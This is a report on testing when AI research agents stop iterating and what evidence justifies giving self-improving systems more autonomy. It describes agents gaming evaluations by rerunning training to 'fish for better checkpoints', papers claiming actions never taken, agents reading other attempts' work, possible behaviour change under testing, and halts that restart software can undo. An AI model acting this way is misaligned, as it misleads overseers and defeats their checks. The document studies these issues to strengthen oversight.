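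The agent shouldn't see the held-out scores, or it could stop at its luckiest result. In AutoResearchExam, a Bespoke Labs benchmark of 29 machine-learning tasks, agents spend 24 hours improving a validation score, while a hidden test score measures how quickly they find solutions that generalise.

### Changing only the stated cost

One correct stop may be a coincidence. An agent that always runs two rounds would get a perfect mark when each round costs $3,000. The tester therefore gives identical copies of the agent the same tasks and the same forecast of gains, and changes only the stated cost of a round. A copy should run three rounds at $1,500 each, two at $3,000, and one at $6,000. An agent that always runs two would lose 0.5 units by stopping too early at the lowest cost and 2 units by stopping too late at the highest.

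An agent that picked one, two or three rounds at random would produce the right pattern once in 27 attempts, so the test needs several copies of the agent at each cost. Each copy should see only one cost. Every copy needs enough money for at least four rounds at the highest cost, which is $24,000, because otherwise the copies with higher costs may stop for lack of funds.

Some changes should not affect when the agent stops. If a round costs $3,000 but a point is now worth $2,000, the agent should still run three rounds. An agent that runs only two is probably reacting to the higher price without comparing it with the gain. The amount already spent shouldn't matter either, so a copy told that the project has spent $500 should stop after the same number of rounds as a copy told that it has spent $50,000.

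If the agent is given the forecast, the test is little more than arithmetic, and a capable model will probably pass. The harder version removes the forecast, so the agent has to estimate the next gain from its own results. An agent that passes only the easier version can weigh costs but forecasts badly. An agent that fails even with the forecast isn't using the cost properly, so better forecasts alone won't help it.

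### Stated risks and visible budgets

The same design can test how the system responds to risk. The cost stays at 1.5 units, and the tester tells different copies that each round carries a 0%, 0.5%, 1% or 2% chance of a 400-unit loss. This adds 0, 2, 4 or 8 units of expected harm per round, so the copies should run three, two, one and zero rounds, respectively. The zero-round case matters because an agent that is willing to stop a loop may still never decline to start one.

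Testers can check how the agent weighs risk by replacing the risk with a certain cost equal to the expected loss. The agent should stop after the same number of rounds whether each round costs 3.5 units with no risk or 1.5 units with a 0.5% chance of the loss. If it runs two rounds in the first case and three in the second, it gives possible harm less weight than an equivalent certain cost.

The previous section recommended a fixed limit on the risk of serious harm, which no gain can justify exceeding. Suppose people set the limit at 1% for the whole run and each round carries a 0.5% risk. The agent may then run two rounds, because a third would bring the total to about 1.5%. The tester then multiplies all the gains by ten. A comparison of averages would now favour four rounds, but the agent should still stop after two. If it runs a third, it has let the larger gains override the limit.

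The tester should also vary the limit on rounds while keeping the cost of a round fixed. At a cost of 1.5, the agent should run three rounds whether its limit is five, ten or forty. If it stops after 3, 6 and 24 rounds, it is using 60% of each limit. Another group of copies should be told the cost of a round but not the limit, so they can't use the budget as a cue. When a copy reaches a hidden limit, the tester should record that the limit ended the run and treat any loss from stopping too late as a minimum, because the copy might have continued.

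### Telling a reasoned stop from other kinds

The table shows how four kinds of stop should respond to three changes.

| Change | Reasoned stop | Habit | False belief that the work is done | Exhausted budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cost of a round | Comes earlier | Stays the same | Stays about the same | Comes earlier if fewer rounds fit |
| Raise an already ample limit | Stays the same | Stays the same, or moves in proportion | Stays the same | Doesn't apply, because the limit must bind |
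| Show the agent failures it had missed | Comes later if they are worth fixing | Stays the same | Comes later | Stays the same |

An exhausted budget is the easiest cause of stopping to identify, because the run continues when the tester raises the limit. The extra rounds also show whether the old limit cut off useful work. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes tests of this kind on ordinary tasks. On software engineering, success rates rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model had levelled off within the standard budget. A loop that exhausts its budget could still be improving or could have levelled off, and the tester may not be able to tell which from the log alone.

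Agents are likely to believe often that their work is finished when it isn't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. An agent that stops because such an assignment looks finished has misjudged the work, even if it judged perfectly what another round would require.

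However, an agent that makes a false report may not believe it. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon test in which nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems. About 114 of the 135 final papers failed a check of scientific integrity, and most of those described actions that the system hadn't taken. If an agent knows that its work is incomplete but reports otherwise, showing it the failures won't change its decision to stop.

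The system's own explanation is weak evidence of why it stopped, because a model can write a plausible reason for a decision it made some other way. The tester can learn more from the forecasts collected before each round, as in the test of goal selection. An agent that predicts a gain of four points at a cost of 1.5 and then stops is not following its forecast. Asking for forecasts may make the agent reason more carefully, so the tester should also run some copies without asking for them.

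Reading logs takes a long time. Kirgis's team spent over a hundred hours analysing its agents' logs, according to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Running more copies of the agents under changed conditions may take less effort.

### The shadow evaluations

The main published tests of research agents didn't vary the cost of a round, so they can't show whether the agents would have responded to a change in cost. They do show what agents did when they could stop with money and time left.

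Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer as if reviewing for a conference. One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for calls to the model and separate credits for experiments. The researchers gave them 120 hours and later added 24.

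The agents narrowed their search quickly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly because of small experiments that couldn't have been conclusive. Both dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

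The personality agent used just over a third of its $3,000, and the other agent about 40%. Both could check their spending at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use what remained. The human reviewers gave the two rejected papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

These agents didn't stop because they had run out of money. They also don't seem to have stopped simply because they thought the work was good enough. By the original deadline, each had handed in a draft with a report that rated it a "Weak Reject", which was too generous, and listed what the agent would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from data about people, who work far more slowly. Habit is another possible cause. In trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off, the agents returned papers within a few days, so at least one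 setting unrelated to the value of the work may affect when this model stops.

Whether the agents stopped too early depends on what they would have done next. The personality agent spent part of its extra day on a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed decisively. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that several more weeks would have led the agents to a positive result. If they are right, the larger loss probably came from not trying other approaches, as the first section suggested, and the agents may even have kept to their chosen approaches for too long. A tester should therefore estimate how much was lost by stopping, compared first with continuing the same work and then with the best use of the remaining budget.

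The researchers repeated the tabular-data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and began scaling up a solution only when little remained. The surrounding software restarted the model whenever it stopped with budget left, so this run doesn't show when it would have stopped on its own.

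The evidence comes from two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The unspent budgets don't depend on the reviewers' opinions, but two runs are too few to show how often the system stops with budget left.

### Continuing after progress has ended

Agents also make the opposite mistake. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an October test in which Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new method for training a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the agents' results with those of a recent method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

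On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain. Its approach slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

When progress stalled, both agents reran nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score through random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their results, although Owen and Bye can't say how much of it was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Under the stopping test, these reruns count as continuing with no expected gain.

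A newer model, Fable 5.1, may have given up too soon on the same task. Its training data probably included the paper on the human method, and it began to implement that method but abandoned it after several negative experiments. The method's inventors did obtain the gains, but stopping wasn't necessarily a mistake. Other models that knew the method or were given the paper also failed to match its results, and Fable 5.1 might have used the rest of its budget without getting the method to work.

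Extra time doesn't guarantee better work either. The Carnegie Mellon test set no time limit. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 19.5 hours on average and scored poorly, while the median run of the leader, GPT-6 Astra, lasted 1.3 hours. Astra also acted as the judge, and the human scientists agreed with its judgments of quality only about two-thirds of the time. These are also different models, and a stronger model may finish sooner. A tester would have to compare longer and shorter runs of the same model to learn whether it stopped at a good time.

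### Premature commitment

An agent can stop considering alternatives long before it stops working. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) define premature commitment as an early choice that prevents useful revision later. They looked for signs of it in a model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text.

Researchers had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions by searching for documents, with ten runs per question. They measured how similar the hidden states were across the ten runs at the fourth step. When the hidden states were more similar, the runs varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this was because runs that had retrieved similar text behaved similarly, and the correlation practically disappeared once the researchers accounted for the text. There was also no correlation on the harder questions.

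The measure didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions the model usually got right and 0.932 for those where it mostly repeated the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Mehta and Datta conclude that they can detect when an agent's behaviour has settled, but not whether it settled correctly or too soon.

When the agent was told, after a few steps, to commit to a strategy, its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral prompt of the same length, but its accuracy didn't improve. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral prompt and 92.3% with neither.

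Stopping consistently is therefore poor evidence of stopping well. If the bug-fixing agent stops after round 3 in all ten runs, it may have found the right point each time, or it may stop there whether or not another round is worthwhile. Changing the cost will usually show which explanation is correct.

A tester can test directly for premature commitment by varying when the agent receives evidence. Suppose the agent drops a search tool in round 1 because it failed on three bugs. One copy then receives a log showing that the tool solved 12 of 20 similar bugs, and another copy receives the same log before round 1. If both copies finish the test using the tool, the first could still change its decision in response to evidence. If only the second uses it and finishes with a gain four points larger, the early commitment lowered the first copy's score by about four points. The test needs several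 pairs of copies, and the late log must arrive while enough rounds remain for the tool to improve the score.

### Why an early stop isn't necessarily prudent

An early stop can have quite different causes, though people tend to read it as caution, especially in a system that could do harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing its own limits* describes a 2025 dispute over reasoning models that ended their output early on hard puzzles. Researchers at Apple saw a failure to reason, while a Spanish team saw a learned strategy in which the models recognised a dead end and stopped. That year, an OpenAI model also responded "no answer" to the hardest problem of the International Mathematical Olympiad instead of inventing a solution.

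The Olympiad response was better than a false proof, but it doesn't show that the model can tell a hopeless problem from a hard one. A model that gave up on every difficult problem would have produced the same answer. The paired tasks from the section on building tests, one impossible and one merely hard, can distinguish such a model from one that gives up only on hopeless problems.

Stopping can also be the riskier choice, because the current version stays in use. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has completed three rounds and its current version has a fault with a 1% chance of causing a 400-unit loss while in use. A fourth round would cost 1.5 units, gain 1 point and repair the fault. The point is worth 1 unit and the repair is worth 4 (1% of 400), so the benefit is 5 units and the agent should run the round. An agent that stops whenever its instructions mention danger will pass the earlier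 risk tests and fail this one. But if people have forbidden further rounds, the agent should stop and report the fault, because the decision is no longer its own.

It can still be reasonable to prefer early stops when stopping too late could do irreversible harm. People can restart a loop that stopped too soon, usually with little loss, but they can't undo a leak of customer data. The tester should include that preference in the stated harm or the risk limit, where the tester can vary it. If the tester instead never penalizes early stops, a system that never does useful work will get the best score.

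### When the system recognises the test

A model that detects it is being tested may stop at a different point than it would in normal use. It might stop earlier to appear cautious or continue longer to appear diligent, so the tester can't correct for the effect by assuming it always shifts the stopping point the same way.

Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that reviewers would grade the papers against a conference's criteria, and they acknowledge that this could have changed the agents' behaviour. They argue that hiding a test from capable models is getting harder, and that openness let them explain exactly what they wanted. An open test is still useful for measuring ability. If an agent stops badly even when it knows that people will grade how it stops, it probably can't be relied on to stop well unobserved. Stopping well in an open test is weaker evidence, because the agent may not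 use that ability elsewhere.

Telling half of the copies that they are in a test partly checks whether the agent behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. If those copies stop after two rounds and the others after four, the result depends on what the agent believes about its situation. If both groups stop after two, either the agent doesn't change its behaviour or the copies that weren't told guessed that they were in a test. A small comparison can also miss a real difference. If the value lost has a standard deviation of 2 units, detecting a one-unit difference four times in five takes about 63 runs in each group.

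Artificial tasks make guessing easier, because few real projects have gains that halve exactly or a price list with prices that double each time. A tester can make the task more realistic by replaying a finished loop from real work, whose later gains are already on record. The agent sees the logs up to some round and decides whether to continue. In a replay, the agent can make only the stopping decision itself, because different choices of what to work on would have produced different logs.

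The most direct evidence comes from real jobs where a bad stop would do little harm. The agent works as usual, and after it stops, the tester picks some of the jobs at random and forces copies of the agent to continue from the saved state. Because the tester picks the jobs only after the agent has stopped, the agent can't tell which ones will be scored. If the agent loses 0.4 units a run through early stops on artificial tasks but 1.5 on the sampled jobs, the artificial tasks are a poor guide to its behaviour in use. The agent may still learn that people sample some of its work, and might then stop carefully on all of it. That would be good while the sampling continued, but it wouldn't show how the agent would behave if the sampling ended.

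## What has to be shown before a system is given more autonomy

A good record in the tests described so far justifies some permissions but not others. Letting an agent pick its next practice task from a list requires much less evidence than letting it rewrite its own improver and run unattended for a month.

### Scales of self-improvement

In September 2026, Duan and colleagues proposed five levels of self-improvement in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The group includes researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the first level only follows improvement procedures that engineers designed. It then starts choosing how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it also decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after its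 release. At the last level, it keeps refining the methods used to improve AI.

A system therefore gains control over its goals gradually, first by choosing its method and then by choosing what to learn. None of the levels in this account depends on who decides when to stop, so a system can reach a higher level without making that decision itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) places its own system at the first three levels. A language model writes a program to control a two-armed robot, tries it in simulation and repairs it. Repairs end after ten rounds, or after three in a row without improvement, and each attempt may use at most $150 and ten hours. People set these limits before the first attempt.

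CNA reports that Duan and colleagues want verified testing environments to establish that an update is safe and beneficial before release. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* adds that developers need a reliable way to tell real gains from exploited weaknesses in the tests, and that the effort is wasted if building and testing successors uses more resources than the benefits justify. This last point compares benefits with resources across a whole research programme, but a system could apparently reach the top level without ever making that comparison itself.

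In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose six levels of self-improvement for robots. At L0, a robot makes no lasting change on its own. At L1, it improves at a single task, and at L2 it also changes its improvement procedure for that task. L3 and L4 correspond to L1 and L2 but require gains across several tasks. L5 requires an independent evaluator to show, under controlled conditions, that each revised procedure produces larger gains than the one before. No robot system in their survey reaches L5. Yampolskiy's 2015 scale also separates getting better within a fixed method from getting better at improving, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that no deployed system has convincingly become better at improving.

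Chojecki's scale, from November 2025, runs from fixed automation (AAI-0) to artificial general intelligence (AAI-4). It combines ten scores, for abilities such as planning, autonomy and self-revision, into a weighted geometric mean. A low score reduces this average more than it would an ordinary one, but high scores on other abilities can still offset it. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 on nine abilities and 0.1 on self-revision gets 0.72 overall.

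Chojecki also defines a self-improvement coefficient, κ, as the growth in capability per unit of resources that the agent itself commits. κ is reasonable for comparing the efficiency of two systems with the same budget, but it is a poor guide to when to stop. In the earlier six-round example, counting only the running cost, κ is 5.3 after one round, 3.1 after three and 1.75 after six, although three is the right number of rounds. A system rewarded for a high κ would stop too early. It could also raise κ by getting people to start the resource-intensive experiments, because κ counts only resources that the agent commits.

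All these scales describe what a system does or can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and the environment it works in. That seems right, because two identical copies of the bug-fixing agent might warrant different permissions if one works on invented bugs in a sandbox and the other on a bank's payment software. A team can also keep a decision for itself even when the system would probably make it well.

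### Which evidence supports which claim

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, distinguish five claims about self-improving systems, each of which needs its own evidence. They also conduct a census of the evidence reported in 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that doesn't | Studies that report it |
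|---|---|---|---|
| Better product: the final version beats the first | Held-out tasks, an independent grader and equal test budgets | Higher scores on the tasks that guided the loop | 54 of 90 (60%) tested on tasks unused for selection |
| Accumulating gains: the system keeps improving over the rounds | A score for each kept version on one fixed held-out set | A single test at the end | 27 of the 45 that make the claim (60%) |
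| Repeatability: the loop works again from the same start | Two or more complete runs, each tested independently | Several tests of one final version | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Better improver: a later improver produces better successors | A swap test | A better product, or an improver that can edit itself | 4 of the 26 that make the claim (15%) |
| Compounding: gains in the improver themselves grow | Repeated swap tests, with the total cost | A few rounds of accelerating scores | No figure |

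Some of these claims can hold without the others. A loop can reach the same final gain in every run without improving in every round, and a loop with a fixed improver can satisfy the first three claims and be very useful. A team that only wants to adopt the final version needs evidence only for the first claim.

A self-improving system can appear to improve when it hasn't. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a loop that tests 99 candidates, all exactly as good as the starting version, and accepts any that scores higher than the current best. If the errors in the scores are independent, the loop will accept about four candidates and report an average gain of 2.5 times the standard deviation of a score. On a test with a standard deviation of three points, that is a false gain of 7.5 points. A tester can measure this effect by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, which contains no useful information,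 and seeing how much the score still rises. Only 17 of the 90 studies reported a control of this kind.

The true rates of good testing are probably lower than the table suggests. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and a human coder independently assessed a random sample of the papers. Where the two disagreed, a third reader who didn't know which judgment was whose sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. Among the 22 recursive self-improvement studies in that sample, 45% had tested on tasks that weren't used for selection and 14% had tested repeated runs. The census also covers only papers on the arXiv preprint server that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, so it can't show what companies test internally.

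### The swap test

The swap test checks whether an improver has become better at its job. For the bug-fixing agent, it would work as follows:

1. Save the improver as it was before round 1 and as it is after round 20.
2. Make identical copies of one version of the agent.
3. Let the early improver work on some copies and the later improver on the others, with $6,000 for each copy.
4. Score the resulting agents on held-out bugs, and repeat the test enough times to rule out luck.

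If the early improver adds an average of five points to a starting version and the later one adds an average of seven to the same version, the later improver is better by two points for that version.

An ordinary run can't provide this comparison, because the early improver works only on early versions and the later improver only on later ones. Suppose the repair rate rose from 40% to 52% in the first few rounds and from 88% to 90% in the last few. The improver might have become worse, or it might have become better but had less left to fix. Comparing versions with equal scores doesn't solve this either. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example in which two versions both score zero, but any improver would raise one by 0.1 and the other by 0.8. The starting copies therefore have to be identical in everything except the improver.

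The starting version can also affect the result. A later improver may have adapted to the round-20 agent and do badly with the original. The tester should start from both versions and decide beforehand how to average the results.

Researchers often report a weaker comparison between one full run in which the improver can change and another in which it stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, scored 50.0% with a changing improver and 39.0% with a fixed one. This suggests that letting the improver change was worthwhile over the whole run, but the two runs produced different versions of the system, so the result doesn't show that a later improver beats an earlier one from the same starting point. It is also hard to swap only the improver in that system, because the same code repairs software and rewrites itself.

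Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report a related comparison, and the proposed method won in 22 of them. Researchers may be less likely to publish comparisons that their method loses. Only four comparisons started from identical copies with matched budgets. Three of those favoured the later improver, and the fourth, which tested a code-improving system called STOP, gave mixed results. In one of the favourable cases, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

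A positive swap test doesn't show why the improver got better. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes another control that keeps the improver but withholds the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs. If the bug-fixing agent's later improver loses its whole advantage without its notes, the team could give the notes to the original improver and avoid the risk of using a rewritten one.

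Showing that self-improvement compounds takes more than showing that the improver gets better. Suppose versions of the improver saved at rounds 0, 10, 20 and 30 add 5, 7, 8 and 8.5 points from the same starting point. Each version is better than the last, which would satisfy the L5 condition that Zhou and colleagues set for robots, but the increase from one version to the next shrinks from 2 points to 0.5. Gains of 5, 6, 8 and 11 points would be evidence of compounding over those rounds, though not beyond them, because the increase grows from 1 point to 3.

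A system that hasn't passed the swap test shouldn't be allowed to rewrite its improver without review. The team can freeze the improver and keep using the loop, because the evidence that the product has improved doesn't depend on the improver changing.

### What choosing and stopping add

A system could satisfy all five claims even if people picked its target and set the number of rounds. Letting the system make either decision requires the tests from the earlier sections, and those tests are only as reliable as the conditions they ran under. Six other things must also hold, and failing some should count more against the system than failing others.

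The most basic requirement is an external halt, a way for people to end the loop without the system's cooperation. The team should trigger it at random moments in harmless runs, including in the middle of training and just before a round that promises a large gain. It should then check that every process and copy has stopped, including those on rented machines. If the command ends the main program in five seconds but a training job on a rented server runs for another 40 minutes and saves a new version, the halt has failed. Software that restarts an agent after a crash, as in the tests of research agents, can also undo a halt unless the halt disables it. Until the halt works, the loop shouldn't run without someone watching it, however well the system decides when to stop, because people need the halt for the times when that decision is wrong.

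The second condition is that the system can't change its limits, including the cap on rounds, the risk budget, the price of a round, the value of a point and the held-out tasks. *MetaRSI / RSI2* proposes five laws of self-improvement, one of which is that whether a result means anything depends on what the system can't rewrite. Zhou and colleagues let a robot revise the step that decides which changes to keep, but only if an outside evaluator judges the revision.

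Telling an agent not to change its limits isn't enough. Bai and colleagues found that agents with command-line access read the work of other attempts when nothing stopped them. The researchers then isolated the agents and audited their sessions. A team should have both people and a sandboxed copy of the agent try to change each limit. If either succeeds, the team should suspend every permission it granted based on scores recorded while the weakness existed, because it no longer knows what those scores measured.

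Third, the grader must not share the errors of the judge that guided the loop. Suppose the loop's judge gives longer explanations higher scores, and its scores rise by ten points, four from better repairs and six from longer explanations. An outside grader with half the same bias will report a gain of seven points. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a case where a model's own judge learned to accept wrong answers, and judges from other model families accepted them too. Using another company's model is therefore not enough to make the grader independent, and the tester has to compare both judges with a reference such as executable tests or an expert panel. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. If the grader turns out not to be independent, the system itself may have done nothing wrong, and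 the right response is to grade the same results again and grant no new permission in the meantime.

A system also needs full cost accounts to decide when to stop. In five of the seven robot programs that Bai and colleagues produced, the first draft was good enough, and the language model's work cost between $4.29 and $8.22 for each. Once they included 13 failed attempts, the average across all seven programs was $55. If a program is worth $30 to its users, the lower figures would justify making more, but the $55 average would not. A system with incomplete accounts can follow its stopping rule perfectly and still lose money every round. Until the accounts include failures, testing and staff time, people should set the system's budget and decide when to extend a run, though the system may still choose what to work on.

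It takes many runs to estimate how often the system decides badly. Based on a 95% confidence interval, five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 52%, and 20 in a row with a rate of up to about 17%. Bai and colleagues note that even 100 trials of their robot without an unsafe movement rule out only rates above 3.6%. If some runs are good and others bad, the team can still let the loop run and have a person approve the version it returns. That works only for harms that approval at the end can prevent, which excludes harms during the run, such as a leak of customer data in round 3.

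The last condition is that the system also performs well in unfamiliar domains, including those where pursuing its chosen goal might make it worse. *RSI-Env* (2026) describes an agent that worked on its own to improve its factual knowledge. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 82.0% to 88.0%, but its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. An agent with the goal of improving in general raised its GPQA Diamond score to 73.2%, but its SimpleQA score fell to 77.2%. If both skills matter equally, the first agent lost about six points across the two tests combined. The best number of improvement rounds for it was then probably zero, but a stopping rule that tracked only factual knowledge would have favoured continuing.

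Testing the system in unfamiliar domains also shows whether it has learned when to stop or only how long its usual practice tasks stay useful. If it fails only on new kinds of work, it can keep its permissions for the kinds where it passed. By contrast, 55% of the recursive self-improvement studies in the human-coded sample claimed a wider scope than they had tested.

A team can hand over goal selection and stopping separately, and each in stages. For goal selection, the system can start by proposing challenges, then choose from an approved list, and later add its own. For stopping, permission to end a run early should come before permission to extend one, since the team can usually restart a loop that stopped too soon. Each permission should lapse when the system changes its improver in a way that could affect these decisions, because the old evidence comes from an improver no longer in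 use. Repeating the full tests after every small edit would be impractical, so the team can use a short set of tasks with known right decisions to check whether the system needs a full retest.

Some researchers doubt that handing over these decisions is the right aim. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue for AI that gets better at doing research with people, from forming ideas to running experiments. They consider this safer and easier to achieve than autonomous self-improvement. Their proposal requires less of the evidence described above, because people would still help choose the work. Their involvement would slow the research if they work more slowly than the system, and people who approve hundreds of proposals a day may stop reading them carefully.

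### Claude's 26% of research work

Anthropic announced in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. The share was under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the newspaper that Anthropic's charts show AI research moving closer to full autonomy.

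The figure is fairly good evidence that Claude can carry out longer pieces of research than before, though the doubt about who made the ratings still applies. It doesn't show that Claude selects good goals, because a task that begins with a prompt already has a goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws the same distinction by comparing a new employee who fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one who investigates a slow network, and a senior one who decides what the team should build next quarter. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in judgement when choosing goals.

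Bad stopping decisions can raise the share of work led. Suppose a laboratory does 100 equal units of research work and Claude leads 26. If Claude prolongs its projects by 20 units that achieve nothing, it leads 46 units out of 120, or 38%. If it instead recognises that ten of its original 26 units are pointless and drops them, it leads 16 out of 90, or 18%. Counting tasks instead of units of work would remove part of this distortion, but would still give a useless task the same weight as a useful one.

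A larger AI share of the work also doesn't show that improvements lead to further improvements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about AI participation in general. Burtsev's model treats the feedback from better AI to faster research as separate from the amount of human participation. Feedback can be strong while people do much of the work, if they can evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently. It can also be weak when AI does most of the work, if human review or a shortage of computing for experiments slows the research.

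Anthropic could learn something about autonomy from Claude's research work by taking a random sample of tasks and recording who proposed each one, who ended it and the total resources it used. Researchers who don't know whether Claude or a person made those decisions could then judge whether each task was worth doing and whether it ended at the right time. The sample should include abandoned work and proposals that nobody pursued, because completed tasks alone would leave out many of the decisions that matter.
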